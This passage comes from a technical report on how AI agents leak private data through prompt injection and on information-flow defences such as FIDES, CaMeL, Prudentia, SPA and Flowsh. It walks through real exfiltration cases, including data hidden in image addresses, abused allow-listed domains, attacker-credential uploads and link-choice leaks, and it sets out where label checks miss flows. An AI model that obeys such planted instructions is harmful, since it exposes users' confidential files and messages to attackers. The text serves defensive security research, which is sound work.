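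The exception is reasonable if the recipient is the only observer. But PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, found that the messages could contain images from outside websites. An attacker who had planted instructions could have the agent write data into an image address. When the user opened the message, her mail program would request the image and so send the data to an untrusted observer, even though the message's only recipient was trusted.

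The address did not have to contain much data. The agent could obtain download links for the user's files that worked without a further login. Willison (2026) points out in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that an attacker who received one of these links could download the whole file. Even a short link therefore needs the same protection as the document itself, so limiting the length of addresses would achieve little.

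If the agent had asked for approval, the user could have stopped the message, provided she noticed the image. Blocking images from outside servers in everything the agent writes would be more reliable and have little downside, because an agent's note to its own user rarely needs one.

### Allow-lists and the people behind a domain

An allow-list is a list of the only destinations software may contact. Copilot's content security policy was one, and builders also use allow-lists to restrict an agent's network traffic. Enforcing the list doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so an attacker can't get around it by persuading the agent to ignore it. The entries are usually domain names, the part of an address that identifies the website. In several cases Willison describes, data reached an attacker even though the list worked as its builders intended.

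In January 2026, researchers showed that a planted instruction could make the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email application, send the content of dozens of emails to an attacker while the user was asking for a summary of recent mail. The emails included financial, legal and medical information. The image policy allowed images from a Google domain that hosts both documents and Google Forms. A form can record data included in a web address, so loading an "image" from that domain submitted the data to a form the attacker owned. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

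A vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce, which lets companies run agents on their customer records, became public in September 2025. Agentforce's image policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at the security company Noma registered the domain, and the agent's answers then sent details of sales contacts to their server. Salesforce corrected the list of allowed domains and also restricted the links its agents may generate, which an image policy does not cover.

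Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only certain domains. One was the domain of Anthropic's API, where any customer can store files. In January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there with an attacker's account credentials, which let the attacker collect them. The domain restriction allowed the upload because it didn't check whose account was being used. Accepting only the user's own credentials could have blocked it.

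Google's coding tool Antigravity had a more obvious problem in November 2025, when its browser's default list included a public service where anyone can create a page that logs incoming requests. Developers use the service for testing, which may be why it was on the list.

These cases have a common cause, which a small formula makes easier to see. Let $S(u)$ be the set of servers that receive the data when software requests the address $u$, including any server to which the first one passes them on. For each server $s$, let $P(s)$ be the people who operate it and $R(s)$ the others who can read what it records. The observers of the request are then

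$$O(u) = \bigcup_{s \in S(u)} \bigl(P(s) \cup R(s)\bigr)$$

A domain allow-list checks only the name of the first server in $S(u)$. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's first chain, that server belonged to Microsoft, but a second one belonged to the attacker. In the Superhuman, Claude Cowork and Antigravity cases, the attacker was in $R(s)$ as an ordinary user of a reputable service. In the Salesforce case, $P(s)$ changed but the domain name did not. A domain's name therefore doesn't identify who can read the data sent there, and its good reputation is weak evidence of who can.

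So for each entry on the list, a reviewer should check who operates the server now, whether it fetches addresses that other people supply, and whether outsiders can have accounts, forms or pages on it. This is hard to do for an entry that covers many sites. The policy that Aim Labs examined allowed every site under SharePoint's domain, where any organisation can have a site. Listing single addresses is safer than listing a whole domain, but someone then has to update the list when a supplier reorganises its website.

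Allow-lists are still worth having. In EchoLeak, the allow-list forced the researchers to find a Microsoft service that would forward the data, and the first one they found worked only if the user cooperated. But Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to find domains that nobody can use to carry data out, and the large platforms that businesses most want to allow are often the hardest to confirm as safe.

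### Rules about who composed the address

Another defence is to check where an address came from. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced a tool that lets its model, Claude, fetch a web page only if the address has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. If an attacker's instructions tell Claude to add private data to the address of a server the attacker controls, Claude has composed a new address that doesn't appear in the conversation, so the software blocks the request.

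The rule depends on which parts of the conversation count as trustworthy. Willison noticed that Anthropic's version for developers accepted addresses from "user messages", where many applications also paste emails and other people's documents. The people who wrote those texts can then supply addresses that Claude is allowed to fetch. Anthropic acknowledged that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted settings or with non-sensitive data. Developers can also combine the rule with a list of permitted domains.

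The Claude chat application had a different gap. Its fetching tool could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. Researcher Ayush Paul found that an attacker could offer Claude a choice of links on a malicious page and learn something from the one it followed. Claude had not composed any of the addresses, so the rule permitted every step. A choice among $n$ links can reveal up to $\log_2 n$ bits, and repeated choices add up. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way.

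Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Willison reports that by 15 July 2026 the company had fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links found in fetched pages. Claude now needs the user or a new search to supply the next address. This makes the tool less useful, because people often research a subject by going from one page to the next. Willison's account of the fix covers the chat application, so developers who use the programming interface would need to check which sources of addresses it accepts.

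Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works with a company's Jira tasks and Confluence documents, had no such rule. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that Rovo's fetching tool would open any address the agent composed. A user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked for help organising her tasks. Rovo sent the content of tasks and documents to the researchers' server without asking for approval. When the user returned to the chat, she saw only the suggested changes to her tasks.

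The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search for Rovo. The switch removed the search function but left the tool that opens search results. An administrator could reasonably have believed the agent was offline, and only a test with a server that logs incoming requests would have shown otherwise. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and published it more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

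Rovo also displayed outside images in its answers, which gave an attacker a second channel. A rule that covers only the fetching tool would leave that channel open. Builders should apply the same rule to every address in the agent's output, including images, links in messages and links in saved files. Applied this way, the rule would have stopped the composed image addresses in EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Superhuman and Salesforce, and the link in ReLeak's saved document.

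The rule would not have stopped the theft from Claude Cowork, where the agent sent the user's files as the content of a request to a fixed, well-known address. The rule also doesn't cover web search queries, which the agent has to write and the search company has to read. A query could still reveal the purchasing manager's price limit, so the agent would have to check the text of each query against who is allowed to know it, just as it would for an event description.

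## Writing down who may read the data and who can see the output

To check an agent's output for leaks, a program needs a list of the people allowed to know the text and a list of the people who will be able to see it. It must keep the first list attached to the data while the agent reads, summarises and rewrites it. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of data, carrying the labels through every step and checking them before a tool call runs.

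### Readers labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system. Each piece of data in FIDES has a confidentiality label, which limits who may learn it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. The simplest confidentiality label has two values, public and secret. These are too coarse for an office, where a salary is secret from most colleagues but not from the payroll team, so the paper also uses a readers label, which lists who is authorised to read the data.

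Suppose A, B and C may read a contract, and B, C and D may read a budget. Anything the agent derives from both documents could reveal either of them, so only people who may read both may read the result:

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

The list of permitted readers can only get shorter as the agent reads more. Nobody can say exactly which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence, so by default the model's output gets the combined label of everything in the context. The purchasing manager's negotiating notes are open to her, Ben and the finance director, and her emails with Carla are open to the two of them. Once the agent has both in its context, the readers label on everything it writes lists only the manager. The check would then stop the agent from telling Carla even the time of the meeting.

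FIDES reduces this problem by letting tools label individual fields of their results, and by storing some results in variables that the model can pass on without reading. It can also be used with methods that identify which messages influenced an answer and ignore the labels of the others.

A builder should check the starting labels carefully. Costa and colleagues assume by default that the user's own messages are trusted and public, though a builder can choose another label. If the purchasing manager typed her price limit into the request itself, the default label would let the agent send it to anyone.

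### The permitted-flow rule

Costa and colleagues allow a tool call to send data through a channel only if every observer of the channel is an authorised reader of the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper by an overlapping group, call this rule "permitted flow". If $O$ is the set of observers and $A$ the set of authorised readers, the rule is

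$$O \subseteq A$$

which is the same as requiring $O \setminus A$ to be empty.

The FIDES paper writes it as $S \sqsubseteq R$, where $S$ is the data's readers label and $R$ is the set of people who can read the channel. The sign resembles the one for "is a subset of", but here it means the reverse. In information-flow control, $x \sqsubseteq y$ means that data labelled $x$ may flow to a place labelled $y$, and stricter labels rank higher. A shorter list of readers is stricter, so

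$$S \sqsubseteq R \iff S \supseteq R$$

A programmer who misread the sign would write a check that works backwards. If only B and C may read a summary, the check would accept an event visible to B, C and D, and reject one visible to C alone.

Suppose C asks an agent to create an event whose description summarises the contract and the budget. The description's label is $\{B,C\}$.

| Event | Observers | Observers who may not read it | Result |
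|---|---|---|---|
| C invites B, and neither shares a calendar | B, C | Nobody | Passes |
| C invites B and D | B, C, D | D, who may not read the contract | Fails |
| C invites nobody, but the whole organisation can read C's calendar | Everyone in the organisation | Everyone except B and C | Fails |

C could still invite D to an event that drew only on the budget, but the software would have to verify that the description contained nothing from the contract. In the simplest planner that Costa and colleagues describe, every argument of a tool call gets the same label. Once the agent had read the contract, the check would therefore reject D's invitation even if the event contained only a title and a time.

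Administrators can open every calendar, so the first event passes only if the company has accounted for them, for instance by adding them to the readers labels of ordinary business documents. Leaving them out of the observers would also make the event pass, but the check would then miss leaks of information that administrators should not see, such as a plan to replace the IT department.

### The trusted-action rule

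Permitted flow limits where data can go, but an attacker's instructions could still make the agent delete a file or book a hotel. Costa and colleagues' other rule, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action", permits a consequential tool call only if no untrusted content influenced it. The integrity label tracks this influence, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labelled untrusted. Once an agent has read a stranger's email into its context, it therefore needs approval for any consequential call.

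An integrity label can also list everyone who might have written the data. When two sources are combined, the new label is the union of their lists, because anyone on either list could have planted an instruction. If A, B and C can edit the contract and B, C and D can edit the budget, all four could have influenced the summary, although only B and C may read it.

The two rules give different protection depending on how a builder combines them:

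| Requirement for a call that sends data | If an attacker plants an instruction | If the agent over-shares with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow alone | The agent may obey, but cannot send data to unauthorised observers | Stopped |
| Trusted action alone | The instruction cannot trigger the call | Not stopped if the agent has read only trusted content |
| Both rules | The instruction cannot trigger the call | Stopped |
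| Either rule | The agent may obey, but can send data only to authorised readers | Not stopped if the agent has read only trusted content |

Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either rule is satisfied, so users can disclose things on purpose. If the purchasing manager asks her agent to send Carla a confidential specification, permitted flow alone would block the message, but the other rule allows it if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context. Specialists call this robust declassification, meaning that data may go to someone outside its readers label, but an attacker cannot cause this.

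The argument for accepting either rule is weaker when the risk is over-sharing. Costa and colleagues reason that when an agent in a trusted context sends data to an unauthorised reader, one can assume the disclosure was intentional. But the purchasing manager asked for a meeting and did not intend to reveal her price limit. If her agent had read only her own notes, its context would be trusted, and the event with the limit in its description would pass. They also acknowledge that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. A builder worried about over-sharing should therefore require permitted flow for every channel that outsiders can see, and treat deliberate disclosures as exceptions for the user to approve.

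Costa and colleagues made this choice separately for each tool when they tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Satisfying either rule was enough to send an email, create an event or add text to a file, but adding participants to an existing event required both. An agent in a trusted context could therefore create an event that showed an outsider confidential text, but it could not add the same outsider to an event that already contained that text. Sharing a file or posting a web page only had to satisfy the trusted action rule, so the software did not check the readers label. These settings suit a test of prompt injection, but a builder who copied them would have little protection against an agent that published something confidential by mistake.

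### CaMeL's capabilities

Google DeepMind's CaMeL attaches similar information to data in what Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) call capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, who extended CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), write that every CaMeL value has *Sources*, which record where it came from, and *Readers*, which record who may read it.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a client's name from emails and other untrusted material. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks the capabilities attached to each value, and checks a policy before every tool call.

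Each CaMeL policy is an ordinary Python function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. One policy permits a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source, which in practice means the user. The permitted-flow rule can be written the same way, as a function that compares the *Readers* of an event's description with the event's guests.

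When an agent reads a calendar event, CaMeL can treat the user and the invitees as the people allowed to read it. Trust can vary within the event, since the description may count as trusted only if the user wrote it. The privileged model usually writes the plan without access to the guest list or the author's identity, so the interpreter has to determine both while the plan is running.

Nikolaou and colleagues tried to check CaMeL's plans before running any tools, which showed how often this happens. Of the 46 read-only AgentDojo functions they examined, their advance check could match CaMeL's confidentiality labels for 23, and only because the output of those functions was public. It worked for 19 of 22 functions in the travel tasks, where data such as hotel reviews is open to anyone, but for only 3 of 14 in the office tasks. An agent that handles mail, calendars and files therefore needs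 to look up most readers labels when it reads the data, rather than take them from a fixed table written in advance.

CaMeL's policies can be more specific than those in FIDES. A CaMeL policy is a function that can check a value's sources, so it could accept an email address from the company directory and refuse one from an incoming message, whereas FIDES's basic integrity label would record only "trusted" or "untrusted". But a reviewer has to read separate code for each CaMeL policy, while Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all their tools. The systems also differ in what the planning model is allowed to read. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, while the model in FIDES can inspect a hidden result, but its later calls are then more tightly restricted.

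### Where the list of observers comes from

Either system can track every label correctly and still leak data if its list of observers is incomplete. Observers are easiest to find in the arguments of the tool call. Costa and colleagues give email recipients and group chat participants as examples, and for those channels the arguments or the membership list are a good start.

Calendar events are harder because an event without guests may still have many readers on a real calendar, as Miggo's demonstration against Gemini showed. The permitted-flow rule would have caught that leak only if the software had counted everyone with access to the calendar as a reader. In one of AgentDojo's simulated attacks, a planted instruction makes the agent create an event with no participants. Costa and colleagues allowed this in their policies on the grounds that such an event leaks nothing, though they add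 that a builder could easily tighten the policies.

Looking up the sharing settings just before the call gives a better list, but the agent usually can't see a guest's settings. If the software then assumes that anyone could be an observer, it can allow only public data through. Many users would find that too strict for meetings with outsiders, so a builder might limit such events to a title, a time and a place that the user has approved.

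Tool descriptions can supply part of this information. Kolluri and colleagues mark each tool as consequential, as sending data out, or as always allowed, and show the model these marks so it can plan around the restrictions. The marks determine which rule the software applies to a tool, but they don't identify who can see the tool's output.

Software can also derive a tool's properties from its code, which avoids relying on the tool author's description. *ACaM* (2026) does this for questions such as whether a tool may leak a secret. A conventional program analysis answers what it can from the code, and a language model answers the rest but cannot change the analysis's answers. In one example, a news tool sends an access token to the news service only to log in, so the model concludes that the tool does not leak the secret. This approach could reveal that a tool contacts a server its description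 fails to mention, but not who reads a particular calendar, because that depends on the account's settings.

For web requests, the first observer is the server that receives the address. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a command-line environment for agents around this idea. They consider it acceptable to fetch a public page unless the address contains confidential data, so a fixed allow-list will be either too loose or too strict. Their software passes all network traffic through a proxy, which checks each request against the labels of everything the agent or the command has read so far. The agent might be allowed to contact a website at first, but not after opening a confidential design document. The proxy judges each request's destination, however, so a builder would still have to know whether that server passes data on to others, as Bing did.

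Kim and colleagues also store the labels with the files that the agent writes, so a later session that reads a file inherits its restrictions. This would help with a weakness in the Gemini and Supabase demonstrations, where the agent's copies lacked the protection of the original records. But the labels are part of the computer's file system, so if the agent pastes the text into an online calendar, other software has to keep track of who may read it.

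If the list of authorised readers is too short, the agent refuses something harmless and the user will probably notice, whereas an observer missing from the list of observers leads to a leak that may go unnoticed. FIDES errs on the safe side by inferring an email's authorised readers from the addresses of its sender and recipients, even though somebody may have shared the email more widely.

Taking readers labels from sharing settings is riskier. If someone has opened a salary file to the whole company by mistake, its label will include the whole company, and the agent may then repeat the salaries in a calendar event that every colleague can see. A readers label also doesn't record why a person may know something, which matters in the theory of contextual integrity. If a manager may read an employee's medical note to arrange sick leave, the label still lists the manager as an authorised reader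 when the agent prepares a performance review.

### What tool annotations declare

The Model Context Protocol would be a natural place for tools to declare their observers, since so many agents connect to tools through it. Its annotations do not do this. The Model Context Protocol defines four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value assumed if the author declares nothing |
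|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

The assumed values are cautious, but none of the hints specifies who may read the data or who will receive it. A developer can truthfully label a tool that fetches web pages as read-only, even though the agent may put a customer's details in the web address. In guidance from March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest, as an example, that a client (the application that runs the agent) might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted source. A builder who did this without checking the other hints would automatically approve the kind of call through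 which Atlassian's Rovo leaked data.

The open-world hint partly makes up for this. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives web search as an example of an open-world tool, and a client could block all such tools once a session has accessed private data. That would prevent the leak through the fetch, but it would also block harmless searches for the rest of the session. It would not stop the agent from saving private text to a company calendar if the tool's author had declared the calendar a closed system.

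Two other parts of the protocol help less than their names suggest. A piece of content can carry an "audience" annotation, but the only permitted values are "user" and "assistant", so it cannot distinguish Ben from Carla. The revision of 28 July 2026 introduced a "cache scope", which sets whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy of certain responses. It applies to lists of tools and to documents that a server offers for reading, but not to the results of tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the tool annotations.

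The Model Context Protocol's annotations may become more detailed. An interest group that evaluates them counts six proposals for changes. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran the protocol in their own products. The group is also considering whether tools should annotate their responses, and whether software should evaluate some annotations at run time. A declaration of who can see a tool's output would need that flexibility, because the same calendar tool can have one reader one day and four hundred the next.

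In the meantime, an organisation that runs both the tools and the client can add its own fields to a tool's metadata, though other companies' clients will ignore them. The maintainers advise against relying on annotations for guarantees. If a tool must not send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access).

### Explicit secrecy

Even with accurate lists, the permitted-flow rule covers only the content of what the agent sends. Costa and colleagues define its guarantee as *explicit secrecy*. Take two versions of the stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let $g$ be the effect of a particular series of tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

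$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means "agree on all public data". In other words, if the secrets change and the same calls run again, everything public must come out the same. A series of calls that copies the price limit from the manager's notes into a public event fails this test, because a different limit would produce a different event.

The definition compares only runs with the same series of calls, so it misses what the agent's choice of calls can reveal. Suppose the purchasing manager tells her agent to invite Carla to a meeting only if Carla's quote is below the price limit. The invitation contains a time and a place, which every guest may know. But if Carla knows how the agent decides, she can infer from the invitation that her quote was below the limit. The order of calls can also reveal information, for example if the agent always writes first to the supplier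 it prefers. Costa and colleagues also leave timing out of their model. If a reply takes longer whenever the agent finds a particular file, the delay could reveal that the file exists.

A stronger property, non-interference, would also cover the choice and order of calls. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Under non-interference, the purchasing manager's agent could not have invited Carla to anything after opening the notes.

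CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that if a secret determines whether a tool call runs, CaMeL applies the secret's label to the call and can block it. They found two gaps. First, CaMeL updates labels only on the branch that runs, so a skipped step can still reveal information. Second, a refusal also reveals information, which can build up when software outside CaMeL's tracking tries again.

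FIDES allows a deliberate exception for small values. A builder can let a yes-or-no answer pass because it carries only one bit. This makes sense for a question about a long document, but sometimes one bit is the whole secret, such as whether the company is about to close an office. Garby and colleagues add that a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their own tests.

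Garby and colleagues instead propose a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every exception is a visible step in the program. They proved a form of non-interference for all programs in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and checked the proof by computer. An observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

For most builders, explicit flows deserve attention first, because in nearly all the demonstrated leaks, including the Gemini event and the EchoLeak images, the agent copied private text outright. In the exception, the Claude case, the agent's choice of links revealed a user's name and employer. Costa and colleagues normally run the check just before tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless, but an application that displays outside images, as in EchoLeak, would have to check its answers too.

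## Checking each tool call before it runs, and what this costs

Labels and rules protect data only if software applies them to every tool call before the call takes effect. Costa and colleagues set out the order of work in FIDES:

1. A tool returns data, and a wrapper around the tool attaches labels to it. The body of an email, for instance, counts as untrusted.
2. The software adds the result to the model's context and combines the new labels with those already there.
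3. The model proposes a tool call, which inherits the combined label.
4. Ordinary code outside the model compares the label with the rule for that tool, such as permitted flow.
5. If the call passes, the software runs it and labels whatever the tool returns or saves. If the call fails, the software refuses it or asks the user.

The fourth step doesn't involve the model, so the check still applies if an attacker has manipulated the model. In the FIDES tests, the model received a message when a call was refused and could then try something else.

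### Why nearly every write ends in a refusal

A context's labels can only become stricter, so an agent that reads a lot soon has almost nobody it may write to. Specialists call this label creep. Suppose the purchasing manager asks her agent to read the week's mail and then book three meetings. Twenty emails from twenty correspondents leave her as the only authorised reader, and one email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted. From then on, the permitted-flow rule blocks any event that somebody else can see, and the trusted-action rule blocks every consequential call.

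Starting each task with an empty context helps a little, but many office tasks consist of reading other people's messages and then acting on them, so the context becomes untrusted in the first step.

### Hiding tool results from the model

FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted data out of the context. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each field's label with the context's label. It moves any field with a stricter label into a separate store and shows the model only a variable name, such as "body of email 1". The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. The software swaps in the real text after the model has chosen the call, so neither the context's label nor the text's label changes.

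This lets the agent invite D to an event containing only a title and a time, which the simplest planner could not do once it had read a contract that D may not see. If the contract stays in a variable, the title and time carry the label of the user's request, and the check fails only if the agent puts the contract into the description. This benefit for confidentiality follows from the design, but Costa and colleagues did not measure it, because their tests hid only untrusted data and left confidential data in view.

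An agent can forward a text unchanged using only variables. To summarize a text, FIDES passes the variable to an isolated model without tools, like CaMeL's quarantined model, and stores the answer in a new variable with the labels of all its inputs. A planted instruction can still spoil the answer, for example by making the summary empty, but it cannot determine the next tool call.

In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on what the data contains. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting. The isolated model first answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker can fit almost no instructions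 into a yes-or-no answer. But if the user says "do what this email asks", the planning model has to read the email itself, and the context then takes on the email's label.

Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that the planning model had to see the data in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of banking and chat tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

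AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and plants attackers' tasks in the data that the tools return. After each run, a program determines whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without checks carried out the attacker's task in 152 runs, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES with its checks off did so in 21 runs. With the checks on, neither agent did so in any run.

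The share of user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack shows the price:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows the effect of label creep. Hiding data recovers part of the loss. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent in travel, where many tools may run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. The checks therefore didn't reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completed, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES completed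 68% of the travel tasks.

Some of the lost tasks ought to fail under these rules. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule is designed to prevent.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. These figures differ enough that a builder should measure the loss on the agent's own tasks and model before deciding.

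### Counting interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to these systems. It counts a refused call as a failed task, while the undefended agent runs every call freely. In practice, they argue, many products without such checks ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore count how often an agent would have to interrupt its user. Let $\tau_i$ be the agent's run on task $i$ and $v(\tau_i)$ the number of calls in it that break the rules. The first measure, the human-in-the-loop load, adds up $v(\tau_i)$ over all completed tasks. The second is the share of $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ interventions each:

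$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

At $k=0$ the agent works unaided. Even basic checks reduce the number of interventions needed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 interventions across AgentDojo. The same agent with label checks needed 32.4 and completed the same share of tasks, 62.5%.

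Their own system, Prudentia, published in February 2026, adds planning to FIDES. The model sees the label of its context and the rule for each tool, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can answer one request to endorse the email before the agent reads it, instead of ten requests to approve the calls.

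| Model | Tasks completed unaided: FIDES | Tasks completed unaided: Prudentia | Interventions: FIDES | Interventions: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 1.9 times fewer interventions and up to 9 percentage points more tasks completed unaided, come from the two smaller reasoning models. GPT-5 gained far more, and GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than without it. Planning around restrictions seems to require a model that reasons well, so these checks may continue to cause fewer interventions and prevent fewer tasks from being finished as models improve. The planning also makes tasks more expensive to run. An office task with GPT-4o cost about 1.7 cents under FIDES and 3.9 cents under Prudentia, though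 Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to make Prudentia cheaper.

Endorsement deserves some caution in an agent that handles private data. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out its confidentiality counterpart, a blanket permission to disclose, because whether a disclosure is proper depends on the situation. But a trusted context alone satisfies their rule for sending data, so endorsing an email also lets the agent send private data to anyone without a further request, unless the builder requires permitted flow as well.

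The measures also assume that the user approves every flagged call in a harmless run and stops every harmful one in an attack, which real users may not do.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. WASP places attackers' instructions in posts and issues on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, while the user asks only for a comment or an upvote. Across four models, the ordinary agent started to follow the planted instructions in 15% to 61% of cases. Prudentia never did, and needed no interventions. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, for instance 85.4% against 62.5% on GitLab with o1, because the planted text no longer confused the planning model.

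The zero is limited evidence because an agent can upvote a post without reading what strangers have written in it, so Prudentia never had to open a variable. The result shows that hiding untrusted content adds almost no overhead when a task doesn't depend on that content, but answering mail and arranging meetings usually depend on it.

### Checking a whole plan before it starts

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) moves the check earlier, before any tool runs. For each request, a planning model writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and it never sees what the tools return. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step would break a rule. The model gets no second attempt.

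Because the checker has the full plan, it can also track indirect flows. If an invitation goes out only when Carla's quote is below the price limit, the invitation inherits the limit's label, so SPA can catch a leak that FIDES misses.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo in August 2026 with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Switching on the label checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of the plans, mostly because a plan fed untrusted tool output into a tool that required trusted input. Attack success fell from 0.4% (four of 949 attacks) to zero. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the checks added very little security against them. AgentDojo doesn't measure over-sharing, though. A fixed plan doesn't prevent that by itself, because the model can plan to put the price limit in an invitation even without an attacker.

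Most of the loss came from the integrity check, which currently rejects a call if even one argument is untrusted. Girrens and Wang suggest separate integrity requirements for separate arguments. A builder mainly worried about leaks could relax the integrity check for some arguments and keep the confidentiality check.

SPA also stores results between requests, along with their labels, and reveals only a description of each one during later planning. In a multi-step version of AgentDojo, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, so the memory remained useful even with the content hidden.

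SPA has a weakness with calendars and shared files that these tests do not show. Each tool has one fixed limit on how confidential its input may be, so a calendar tool has the same limit whether an event has no guests or ten outsiders. A builder could work around this by giving the agent two calendar tools, one for internal events and one for events with outside guests.

### Letting a command run, then checking its effects

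A complete plan doesn't help with a command line, because one short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files, and nobody can reliably predict its effects from the command's text. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore runs the command in an isolated environment and monitors which files it opens and which servers it contacts.

Flowsh treats file changes and web requests differently because file changes can be undone and web requests can't. It writes file changes to a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the rules allow them, and otherwise asks the user to accept or reject them all together. Accepting only some could leave a project broken, for example with a settings file that points to a file the command has renamed. A web request can't be held in a temporary layer, so the proxy has to block a forbidden one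 before it is sent. The agent can then ask for permission and try again. The same distinction applies to other write actions. An application can hold back a draft or a file for review, but not an email that has already been sent.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that prompted the user for approval whenever it could not guarantee an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test with no user available to give approval, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

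These losses are much smaller than SPA's, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Flowsh still over-counts, because it treats a file as read as soon as a command opens it and gives everything from one website the same label, including a trusted colleague's code and a stranger's comment on GitHub.

### When a call names no recipient

All of these checks compare data with a destination, and the destination is often missing from the call. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied systems in which several agents share a task, and listed seven channels through which data can leave an agent's private context:

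| Channel | Does the record name an addressee? |
|---|---|
| Final answer to the user | No |
| Messages between agents | Yes |
| Arguments of a tool call | No |
| Results of a tool call | No |
| Shared memory | Only when an agent reads from it |
| Logs and visible reasoning | No |
| Files and other products | No |

Calendar events, comments and saved files all leave the agent in tool call arguments or as files. For these channels, a recipient-based check cannot compare the readers label with the actual readers until other software looks up who has access.

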